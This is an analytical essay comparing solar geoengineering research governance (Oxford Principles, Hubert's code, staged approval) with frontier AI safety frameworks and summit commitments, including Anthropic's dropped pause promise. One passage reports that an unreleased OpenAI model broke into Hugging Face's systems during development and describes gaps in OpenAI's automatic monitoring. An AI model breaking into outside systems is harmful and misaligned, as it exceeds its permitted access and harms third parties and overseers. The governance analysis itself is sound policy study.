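# Lessons from solar geoengineering research governance for governing frontier AI research

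## The two fields and why their rules are compared

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification or management (SRM), is a set of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Technically the two have almost nothing in common. Solar geoengineering is a branch of atmospheric science that relies mostly on computer models and has released very little material into the atmosphere, while frontier AI is an industry whose products are in daily use. Their rules are compared because both fields face the question of how research should proceed when nobody yet knows what the finished technology would do and most of the people it would affect have no part in the work. Geoengineering's researchers, funders and critics have worked on that question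 since 2009. Their answers include principles, codes of conduct, registries, size thresholds and staged approval, and most of these have some counterpart in AI.

### How reflecting sunlight would cool the Earth

The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared heat, and its temperature holds steady when the two balance. Greenhouse gases trap some outgoing heat and upset the balance. Radiative forcing is the size of that initial imbalance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the United Kingdom's national academy of science, estimates that carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times has caused a forcing of about 2.3 W/m².

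Reflecting sunlight produces a forcing opposite in sign to that of carbon dioxide. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, estimate that most methods would scatter perhaps 1% of incoming sunlight. The global average at the top of the atmosphere is roughly 340 W/m², so 1% is 3.4 W/m², which in theory is enough to outweigh the forcing from the carbon dioxide. People who want to limit the size of experiments have used this unit because it applies to both a balloon test and a planetary programme.

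Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied method, imitates the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its particles slightly cooled the planet for a time. In the usual proposal, aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, which begins at about 8 km at high latitudes and higher in the tropics. Over about a month, the gas would oxidise and combine with water to form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter sunlight. According to Parson and Keith, aerosols last more than a year and a half at around 20 km but only a few days when released at the surface, so the same forcing needs about a hundredth of the material. Planes that can fly above 20 km carry only a few tons, so suitable aircraft do not exist yet, but Parson and Keith are confident that manufacturers could develop them from existing engines and airframes.

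Marine cloud brightening works much lower down, in roughly the first kilometre of the atmosphere. Sprayers would send fine sea salt into low ocean clouds. Cloud droplets form around such particles, so adding particles gives a cloud more and smaller droplets, which together reflect more light. Ship exhaust sometimes has the same effect, leaving bright tracks visible to satellites. The Royal Society considers the climate effects of cloud brightening much less well understood than those of stratospheric injection, and both less well understood than greenhouse warming.

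There is little field evidence for either method. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati 2025) gives the example of an outdoor experiment that releases roughly a kilogram of aerosol, far less than a plane flight emits. Parson and Keith note that experiments millions to billions of times too small to have a discernible effect on the climate have still met particularly strong opposition. The objectors are mostly concerned about what a successful experiment might lead to, rather than the release itself.

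### Why the prospect alarms people

Some of the alarm is about large regional changes, which can occur even as the average global temperature falls. In the models, these changes depend heavily on where the particles are injected. Injecting them only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could shift tropical rainfall on a large scale. Even a well-coordinated programme would leave the world with less rain on average than it would have without one, and would do nothing directly about the carbon dioxide that is acidifying the oceans. The Royal Society also warns that researchers cannot yet use the models to identify with confidence which regions would be worse off.

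Stopping the injections would itself be dangerous. The particles fall out of the air within a couple of years while much of the carbon dioxide stays, so somebody would have to keep replenishing them, possibly for many decades or even centuries. If the injections stopped, the climate would return to roughly its unmasked state within one or two decades, and a degree of hidden warming would arrive faster than many ecosystems could adapt. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

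Another worry, known in the literature as moral hazard or mitigation deterrence, is that the mere prospect of a cheap remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Parson and Keith trace this worry to before 1992, and think a 1996 paper seemed to confirm it by suggesting that SRM could largely replace emissions cuts. Whether the effect would occur is still disputed.

The last of the main fears is that one country might act alone. Peterson and Nicholson's *When Governance Lags* (March 2026) reports that some analysts think a single state or a small coalition could plausibly go ahead without international agreement, because injection could be quick and comparatively cheap. The more recent *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. But Lazard's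 *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly look to these technologies for a strategic advantage, and rivalry between capable governments may be the likelier danger.

Nobody has settled who would make decisions about solar geoengineering. *Who decides?* (2026) comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder with a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling. The paper describes two studies of how such decisions might play out. In both, politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations more than the climate did, and the participants often overlooked the scientific experts.

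### From training run to release

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting those numbers until the network predicts text, code and images well. Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic, and regulators have used the total as a rough proxy for how powerful a model might be. In the second stage, developers make the model useful by showing it examples of good behaviour and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and completed tasks.

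Evaluation is supposed to come next. Testers inside the company, and sometimes outside it, examine what the model can do, such as give substantial help with a cyberattack or carry out AI research by itself. They also examine what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the steps they will take if they find them.

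Meanwhile the company's own staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments. This use, called internal deployment, can begin well before the public hears of the model. Release takes two main forms. A developer can keep the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, on its own servers and sell access, so it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone copy and alter them and can't be undone.

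The order is less fixed than this account suggests. Companies test models partway through training, use them while testing continues, and keep changing them after release. A model therefore has no moment as obvious as the launch of a geoengineering balloon.

Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Geoengineering research developed mainly in universities, funded by grants and philanthropy, although start-ups have recently entered the field.

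### What counts as governance

Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, define governance as the structures and processes that organise and guide behaviour on matters of public interest. Regulation is only one part of it. They sort its forms by four contrasts:

- **Public or private.** Laws and government policy are public. A university's own guidelines on consulting the public are private.
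- **Local or global.** A city council's permit sits at one end, a United Nations resolution at the other.
- **Mandatory or voluntary.** Disclosure requirements and permits bind people; codes of conduct and best practices do not.
- **Enabling or constraining.** Public funding pushes research forward, and a moratorium holds it back.

Any governance measure can be classified by whether it is public or private, local or international, mandatory or voluntary, and constraining or enabling. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a cloud-brightening experiment on a decommissioned aircraft carrier. That decision was public, local, mandatory and constraining. The Degrees Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, has funded more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries to study SRM. This funding is private, international, voluntary and enabling. An AI company's safety framework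 is private and constraining, and it is voluntary where no law requires it.

How much governance a field has depends heavily on how governance is defined. Parson and Keith call the present landscape for SRM thin, while Jinnah and Dove call it quite rich, though they look at many of the same documents. Parson and Keith ask whether any international body has both a mandate to control SRM and the capacity to do so effectively, and they find none. Jinnah and Dove also count expert reports, codes and academic proposals, because these are meant to set norms for researchers. The wider definition suits a comparison with AI, where so many of the rules are documents that companies wrote for themselves. But it counts a document as governance even if no experiment ever changed because of it, and Jinnah and Dove did not measure the documents' influence in their paper.

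The table draws on Jinnah and Dove for the years up to 2024. Later entries come from *Governance and Policy*, a running list maintained by the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a US non-profit.

| Year | Main events in solar geoengineering governance |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen calls for research, breaking a taboo |
| 2009 | Royal Society publishes its first report; British academics draft the Oxford Principles |
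| 2010 | Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopt a non-binding call for restraint; UK funders back SPICE, a project with a planned outdoor test |
| 2015 | US National Academies issue their first report on SRM |
| 2017–18 | Scholars publish a code of conduct and the Tollgate Principles on ethics |
| 2019 | Switzerland and its partners withdraw a resolution at the UN Environment Assembly |
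| 2021 | US National Academies recommend $100–200 million for research |
| 2022 | A group of mainly European scholars proposes an international non-use agreement |
| 2023 | Mexico announces a prohibition after a start-up's balloon launches; African environment ministers call for non-use |
| 2024 | Harvard cancels its SCoPEx experiment; Alameda halts cloud brightening; Tennessee bans atmospheric releases |
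| 2025 | ARIA announces its research projects; Florida and Louisiana pass bans |
| 2026 | Non-profits launch a voluntary research governance platform; the Council of the EU calls for a moratorium on deployment; the UK government opposes deployment and supports responsible research |

Jinnah and Dove concluded that academics and non-profits, mostly in a few rich countries, had done most of this work while public authorities held back. In the entries after 2024, governments and legislatures appear more often, usually to rule out or restrict deployment. They have done much less to set up oversight of research.

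### The grounds for a comparison

Both technologies could affect the whole world from a few places. Particles released into the stratosphere spread far beyond the country that released them. A model trained in California can reach users almost anywhere, and if it makes cyberattacks much easier, it endangers people who have never used it. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) treats even civilian AI as an international security problem.

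Consent is difficult in both fields because the people affected have no part in the decisions. A farmer who depends on the monsoon has no vote in the country that might alter it, and the people whose work or safety a new model changes had no say in its training.

Both fields also face deep uncertainty. The Royal Society thinks it might take decades to detect SRM's effect on surface temperatures with confidence, because natural variation would mask it. AI developers get results much sooner, but they cannot fully predict a model's abilities before training it, and tests can miss abilities or tendencies that appear later in use.

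The parallel is weakest on timing. The Royal Society's 2009 report held that governance must come before deployment, which is still possible for geoengineering but only partly possible for AI. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models, so rules can come before large-scale use only for later, more capable systems or for uses that companies have not yet begun.

### Who has made the comparison

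Most of the explicit comparisons come from geoengineering specialists who treat AI as a warning, and most of those specialists belong to one organisation. Talati, who founded DSG and sits on ARIA's oversight committee, argues that AI spread without any shared global framework as hype and profit outpaced regulation, and that solar geoengineering still has a short time in which to do better. Talati is right about the missing framework, but the account of AI is too sweeping in places. Talati sees little to no transparency about who is building the systems, although the main developers are well known and publish a good deal about their models.

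Peterson and Nicholson, also of DSG, set out a fuller programme that draws lessons from three technologies: gene editing for how it disrupted institutions, carbon dioxide removal as a new climate response that grew faster than its oversight, and AI for what it shows about security and restraint. They offer the comparisons as "orientation rather than prediction". The instalment on carbon removal, *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, 2026), followed in April. It argues that technical momentum in that field had moved ahead of deliberation, and it names AI as the next case.

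In June 2026 DSG and the Institutional Architecture Lab brought together nearly twenty people from AI, public health, energy and climate intervention. Peterson (2026) reports in *Readiness Is Not a Destination* that AI and solar geoengineering increasingly face the same questions about legitimacy, fragmented institutions and decisions under uncertainty. One participant asked who benefits if governance stays weak, a useful question because some actors may prefer that rules lag behind technology. Another said the field had not settled whether solar geoengineering is the pandemic or the vaccine, and there is much the same disagreement about AI.

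Few works apply lessons from solar geoengineering to AI governance. RAND, the US research organisation, used nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering as precedents for governing AI. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* draws on shale gas, batteries, renewable power and the long effort to address climate change. Tang and Kemp (2024) come closer in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, which includes a case study of stratospheric aerosol injection. They think its lessons are likely to help the study of other global catastrophic risks.

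The most concrete link between the two fields is indirect, through responsible innovation. Boulanin and colleagues recommend it as a first step for civilian AI, and according to Jinnah and Dove, the same school of thought inspired the criteria that British funders applied to SPICE. There appear to be few direct comparisons of the two fields, and these cover only broad patterns. Most claims that a particular geoengineering code or registry holds a lesson for AI are therefore inferences from two separate records.

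## Principles agreed before large experiments

When a technology is too new for detailed rules, researchers often agree on principles first. Geoengineers and AI researchers both took this method from molecular biologists. In 1974 genetic engineers voluntarily stopped experiments that moved genes between species, according to an Economist article quoted in *The "Oxford Principles" for Geoengineering Regulation* (2010). In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and, according to Big Think, issued a joint statement setting conditions on research, particularly on work with pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health, which had co-sponsored the meeting, issued guidelines for its grant-holders in 1976, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding.

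Climate researchers held a meeting at Asilomar in 2010, with Paul Berg, the biochemist who had led the 1975 meeting there, as honorary chair. AI researchers held one in 2017. Non-profits organised both meetings and, unlike a public funder, had no power to make scientists comply with the principles agreed there.

### The five Oxford Principles

The climate researchers who went to Asilomar already had a draft to work from. In September 2009 the Royal Society had recommended a code of practice for geoengineering research, and a committee of the British House of Commons then opened an inquiry into regulation. On 10 December five academics, most of them based in Oxford, sent the committee a five-page submission. Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues (2009), in *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research*, offered a starting point for international regulation, covering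 both sunlight reflection and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Their principles were:

1. Geoengineering to be regulated as a public good. Companies may help to deliver a technique, but public bodies should regulate it in the public interest.
2. Public participation in decisions. Wherever possible, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent.
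3. Disclosure of research and open publication of results. This includes research plans and negative results.
4. Independent assessment of impacts. A body separate from the researchers should examine environmental and socio-economic effects, including the risk of becoming locked in to one technology or to vested interests.
5. Governance before deployment. Nobody should take a decision on deployment until robust governance structures are in place.

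The authors were specialists in science and society, international law, ethics, the psychology of risk and carbon removal. Two of them had served on the Royal Society's working group. Jinnah and Dove write that the committee appointed them, but the authors later described themselves as an ad hoc group that submitted evidence. If that is right, the best-known principles in the field began as an unsolicited draft by five people, and any authority the principles have came from the bodies that took them up.

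The committee endorsed the Oxford Principles in March 2010 but noted that some needed further development. The University of Oxford's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles* presents the government's response that September as accepting the principles as government policy. The university wrote that document to demonstrate the impact of its research, and in the passage it quotes, ministers went less far, welcoming the principles as a basis for developing future rules.

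### From a principle to a decision

A reviewer could not decide from these five statements whether to approve a particular balloon flight. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013) replied in *The Oxford Principles* that this was deliberate, because the techniques differ too much for one set of instructions and they wanted the principles to work as legal principles do. Nobody can list in advance every way in which a doctor might be negligent, but a court can still apply a general rule against negligence to the case at hand.

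They also proposed a procedure for applying the principles. Before each stage of work, from computer simulation through laboratory tests and field trials to any deployment, researchers would write a protocol explaining how they had dealt with each principle. A competent third party would question them on it and could withhold approval. A university ethics committee might be enough for modelling. An outdoor experiment might need a funding body or an independent panel, and if its effects could cross borders, the reviewers should include representatives of every country it might affect.

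The precedent for the Oxford Principles was the Belmont Principles of 1979, which concern medical research on human subjects in the United States. Belmont's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice are at least as vague as any of the Oxford Principles, but review boards at American hospitals and universities refer to them when approving or rejecting studies. Geoengineering has no such network of boards, although British funders did use staged approval for the balloon test planned by one project, SPICE.

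### What later drafters changed

More than 175 people from fifteen countries attended the 2010 Asilomar meeting. Its scientific committee afterwards drew up five recommendations, starting from the Oxford text. According to *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* (Leinen, 2011), the main addition concerned liability. Governments were to settle who would pay if a large experiment did damage and how much proof a claim would need. The committee also wanted assessments repeated as research progressed. Risk assessments were to count the knowledge lost by not doing an experiment, a change that strengthens the case for going ahead.

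The committee weakened or dropped some of the Oxford demands. It kept the word "consent" in a heading, but the text beneath requires only participation and consultation. It dropped governance before deployment as a separate principle, although it did ask for government oversight of large-scale research, which would come before deployment. Leinen, whose organisation sponsored the meeting, left funders and governments to work out whether they could put any of this into practice. The Economist wrote that the meeting had made little progress beyond largely endorsing the Oxford list.

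Gardiner and Fragnière (2018) proposed a deeper revision in *The Tollgate Principles for the Governance of Geoengineering*. They objected that the Oxford Principles deal mostly with procedure and too little with justice, respect and legitimacy. They particularly disliked the term "public good". In everyday speech it can mean a matter of public concern, but in economics it means something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others, like the beam of a lighthouse. A cooled climate might fit the economic definition, since nobody could opt out of it, but it could still leave some people worse off, and calling it a public good makes the question of who benefits sound settled.

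Their own Tollgate list is named partly for the idea that an ethically defensible policy must meet certain conditions, as a traveller must pay a toll. As Jinnah and Dove summarise it, the list keeps notification and consultation but adds accountability between nations, the protection of basic interests such as human rights, and respect for established norms including justice and autonomy. Researchers could therefore disclose everything, consult everyone and pass an independent review, and still violate the principles if the policy they were serving was unjust. This improves on the Oxford list but makes the reviewer's job harder, because it is much easier to establish whether a consultation took place than whether a policy is just. *Beware the Toll Dodgers* (Gardiner and Obst, 2026) defends the principles against critics and warns against people who would disregard ethics.

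### The nearest commitments in AI

No AI document has quite the same role as the Oxford Principles, and different groups wrote the main candidates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting. Its staff drafted a list of principles from existing reports, surveyed the participants beforehand and revised the list in small groups. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 final principles. That threshold helps identify points of agreement, but it tends to exclude anything that a sizeable minority of researchers or companies would find burdensome.

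At a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul the following year, sixteen companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which included a voluntary commitment to publish safety frameworks. Summits in Paris and New Delhi followed.

Disclosure has the clearest counterpart in AI governance. The 2017 *Asilomar AI Principles* call for a culture of transparency among developers, and the governments at Bletchley encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The companies that made commitments at Seoul promised to be open about how they carry them out, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

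This is much narrower than the Oxford version, under which researchers would publish their plans and all their results. Rayner and colleagues allowed no exception for national security and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted secrecy. They knew that malicious readers might misuse published research, and discussed the dispute over publishing experiments on a mutated bird flu virus. But the case for withholding some information is stronger in AI, because anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model, whereas a reader of a paper on stratospheric particles would still need a fleet of aircraft to release them. The commercial exception is harder to justify on these grounds, especially as the company decides when it applies.

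The Seoul commitments also include a form of independent assessment. Signatories agreed to have both staff and outsiders attack their models in search of severe risks, and said that risk assessments should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". Under the Seoul text, the developer considers the reviewer's findings and then makes the decision, whereas a reviewer under the Oxford scheme could refuse permission. Assessors under the Oxford scheme were also meant to look at vested interests and technological lock-in, while the Seoul commitments concentrate on severe risks from particular models.

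The Seoul commitments include only a weak form of public participation. Companies undertook to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company could satisfy that wording by reporting that nobody does. Stratospheric aerosols, like a general-purpose model, might affect almost anyone, and "The Oxford Principles" concluded that such a technique would probably require global agreement.

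The Oxford principle that geoengineering should be regulated as a public good has almost no counterpart in the AI texts, although they contain plenty about sharing benefits. One of the 2017 principles is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, rather than for one state or organisation. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which NewsX (2026) reproduces, opens with the welfare and happiness of all. These statements concern who should gain from AI, whereas the Oxford principle concerns who should control the technology. Its drafters interpret it as including a presumption against exclusive control by private individuals or corporations. The Bletchley and Seoul texts leave companies' ownership of frontier models unchanged. At Bletchley, governments favoured "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and left each country to classify risks in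 its own way.

Some models had already been deployed by the time the summits began, so governance before deployment could cover only later ones. The nearest equivalent is the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. This puts a condition before release, but each company sets the thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, and judges whether it has met them. The 2017 principle on systems that improve or copy themselves is closer in spirit because it called for strict control measures before the capability existed, though it did not specify who would impose them.

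Later summit texts have attracted more signatures but no firmer commitments. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments.

### Whether anyone behaved differently

Parson and Keith wrote in 2013 that the groups drafting principles had agreed that research was necessary, that it needed governance, and that larger experiments needed more scrutiny. But the groups had not defined "large" or settled whether scientists could regulate small experiments themselves. Without those decisions, no agency could turn the principles into a procedure, and Parson and Keith proposed numerical limits instead.

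In 2012 a Haida village paid for a project that spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over the ocean off British Columbia, hoping to revive salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. The project apparently went ahead without the Canadian authorities' knowledge, yet it broke no international law. Since the money came from outside science, the organisers did not have to satisfy peer reviewers or a research council. More precise principles would not have stopped the project unless somebody had the authority to enforce them.

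Gardiner and Fragnière disagree with the complaint about abstraction. They think general principles can be an advantage because they leave room for properly informed judgement later, and their own list is just as general. The two main criticisms therefore call for different changes. Parson and Keith wanted principles that an official could apply, which a longer list of values would not have provided, while Gardiner and Fragnière wanted a fuller account of what would make geoengineering right or wrong.

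Jinnah and Dove see governments as the main problem. They describe the field's history up to 2024 as mostly "talk" and want more "walk", meaning that states should turn the existing principles into working institutions. That could involve a national research programme, a public consultation or a commitment not to develop the technology. The 2024 cloud-brightening test in Alameda supports their description. The researchers obtained permission from city staff but did not publicise the experiment before it began, to minimise controversy. The Oxford Principles had called for notification and consultation more than fourteen years earlier, yet a team of university scientists could still treat both as optional.

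The best defense of the principles is that people kept using them. Jinnah and Dove find them repeated in nearly all later expert assessments. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, drew on the Oxford, Asilomar and Tollgate lists for its *Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research*. The evidence from funders is less direct, because the research councils behind SPICE insisted on public engagement but were following responsible innovation rather than the Oxford list. Repetition is also weaker evidence when a fairly small group of experts writes many of the reports.

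Still, it probably affected what people in the field felt able to defend. Stardust Solutions, a start-up developing stratospheric aerosol injection, hired the former United Nations official Janos Pasztor to advise it on governance. Pasztor recommended maximum transparency and outside validation, and urged the company to consider making its intellectual property freely available, since many people considered private ownership of such technology inappropriate. Stardust welcomed the advice but, when Jinnah and Dove wrote in 2025, had not said it would give up exclusive rights.

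Much the same happened in AI with independent testing. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. The earlier agreement gave the magazine grounds to ask the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

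## Voluntary codes and company safety frameworks

A principle such as "consult the public" leaves open whom a scientist should consult and what to do if people object. Geoengineering specialists have tried to settle such details in codes of conduct meant for everyone in the field, while each AI company writes its own safety framework. It helps to compare the two by asking who writes the document, whom it binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, who can change it and what happens after a breach.

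### Codes for a whole field

Anna-Maria Hubert, a legal scholar at the University of Calgary, launched a code of conduct for geoengineering research in October 2017. According to C2G2's *A code of conduct for geoengineering research*, the code took three and a half years to develop and was meant to guide decisions in "what remains a largely unregulated space". Hubert interviewed policymakers, held workshops, and invited experts and the public to comment.

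The *Code of Conduct for Responsible Geoengineering Research* (Hubert, 2017) is addressed to almost everyone who might play a part: states, funders, scientific academies, businesses, foundations and individual scientists. Most of the guidance concerns outdoor experiments. Under the code, the organisers assess the likely effects before going ahead, and someone independent of the project reviews the assessment. The organisers tell the interested public early, and nobody decides until there has been time to consider comments. Whoever authorises the experiment gives written reasons and sets conditions to limit harm. If the plan changes in a way that might have new effects, the organisers assess it again. After the experiment, they monitor the effects and publish the results, including null results and any damage.

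An outsider could verify most of these steps, whereas compliance with the Oxford Principles was much harder to check. But Hubert did not specify who should do the review or make the decision. Several duties apply only "to the extent practicable". The only enforcement provision is that "efforts should be made" to promote compliance, and it does not specify who should make them.

Some of the code restates international law. States already have a duty to prevent significant harm across their borders and to warn the countries at risk, whether or not they accept the code. However, a test that releases a kilogram of particles would hardly cause significant harm abroad. The binding parts therefore apply least to the small experiments that scientists have proposed.

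Hubert (2021) returned to the idea in *A Code of Conduct for Responsible Geoengineering Research* and set it in a polycentric system, in which many authorities each govern a part and none is in overall charge. A code could give these authorities common objectives.

The American Geophysical Union (AGU) took a broader approach. AGU's *Ethical framework aims to counter risks of geoengineering research* (2024) announced principles on responsible research, climate justice, public participation, transparency and governance. Envirotec's *Geophysical experts call for ethical framework in geoengineering deployment* (2024) reports that the principles apply to laboratory work and computer modelling as well as field tests. The transparency principle covers who funds the research, which Hubert's list of things to publish omits. But the AGU principles are less precise about procedure, and AGU only encourages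 researchers, funders and policymakers to adopt them.

Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) expresses hope that the wide participation in AGU's process will lend authority to earlier codes, including Hubert's. It also warns that a respectable framework could make geoengineering seem a normal part of climate policy and help justify slower emissions cuts. AI companies' safety frameworks carry a similar risk, because a published safety procedure can make a dangerous project look well managed.

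Documents like these gain force when an organization with power over researchers adopts them. A funder could make compliance a condition of its grants, a university could add the code to its ethics review, and a journal could ask authors to declare that they had followed it. AGU publishes journals, so it could ask for this declaration itself. Hubert's code is addressed to all such bodies but does not oblige any of them to act.

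The cloud-brightening researchers in Alameda kept their plan quiet, contrary to both Hubert's code and the Oxford Principles. The city council stopped the work through its legal power over the site, not through any code.

### How a company framework works

A company safety framework is mostly a list of conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place or hold the model back. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread the practice further and set the Paris summit the following February as the deadline.

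The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ties some safeguards to what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that pass it, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, and says the policy led it to build better filters than it otherwise would have.

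Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report covering what its models can do, what safeguards they have, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The Trust is an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

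OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework works in much the same way, and its thresholds are called critical capability levels.

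| | Hubert's code | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A legal scholar, after consultation | The company | The company |
| Whom it addresses | States, funders, businesses, scientists | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who decides on a case | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
| Who checks | An arm's-length reviewer, not named | A third party reviews procedure about once a year; outsiders review some risk reports | A committee of the board |
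| Who can change it | Not specified, though it calls for periodic review | The board, in consultation with the trust | The company |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None beyond internal correction | None |

Anthropic's outside checks are limited. The yearly review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its judgements about safety were sound. A full external review of a risk report is compulsory only when the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. In a full review, however, the reviewers see almost everything, must have no financial interest in the company, and can publish their disagreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the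 company.

These frameworks have at least changed what companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by requiring its strictest security for all work on Astra, and that a significant number of research jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard. The company also extended its automatic monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Geoengineering codes have never imposed a comparable burden, although they have never had a project of that scale to govern.

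The same episode exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company thought riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun rewriting the framework and that most of it dated back to 2023. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

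There was also some doubt about who at OpenAI was responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can do little to check which account is right, and this matters because a voluntary framework depends on the staff who carry it out.

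### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it, such as a July 2026 change that requires Anthropic to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

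The most controversial change to Anthropic's policy came on 24 February 2026. The original policy relied on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

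The word "implicitly" left room for argument. In a discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that an early account of such if-then promises had relied on government action and discussed escape clauses. Another replied that the same account included a promise to delay "if needed", and that it would be strange to read this as allowing an exception whenever rivals carried on. The phrase "to the extent practicable" in Hubert's code has the same weakness, since a promise with unclear exceptions is hard to enforce even when everyone knows who made it.

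Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but political attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

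All of this contributed to a broader argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

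The argument is serious, but it would excuse a company from almost any promise that put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it removed the promise before anything had tested it. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had left the higher safety levels largely undefined. It had committed to pause until it met standards it had not written. It could have kept the promise and written easy standards. The company says it rejected that course because it would have undermined the policy's purpose, and openly dropping the promise was probably more honest.

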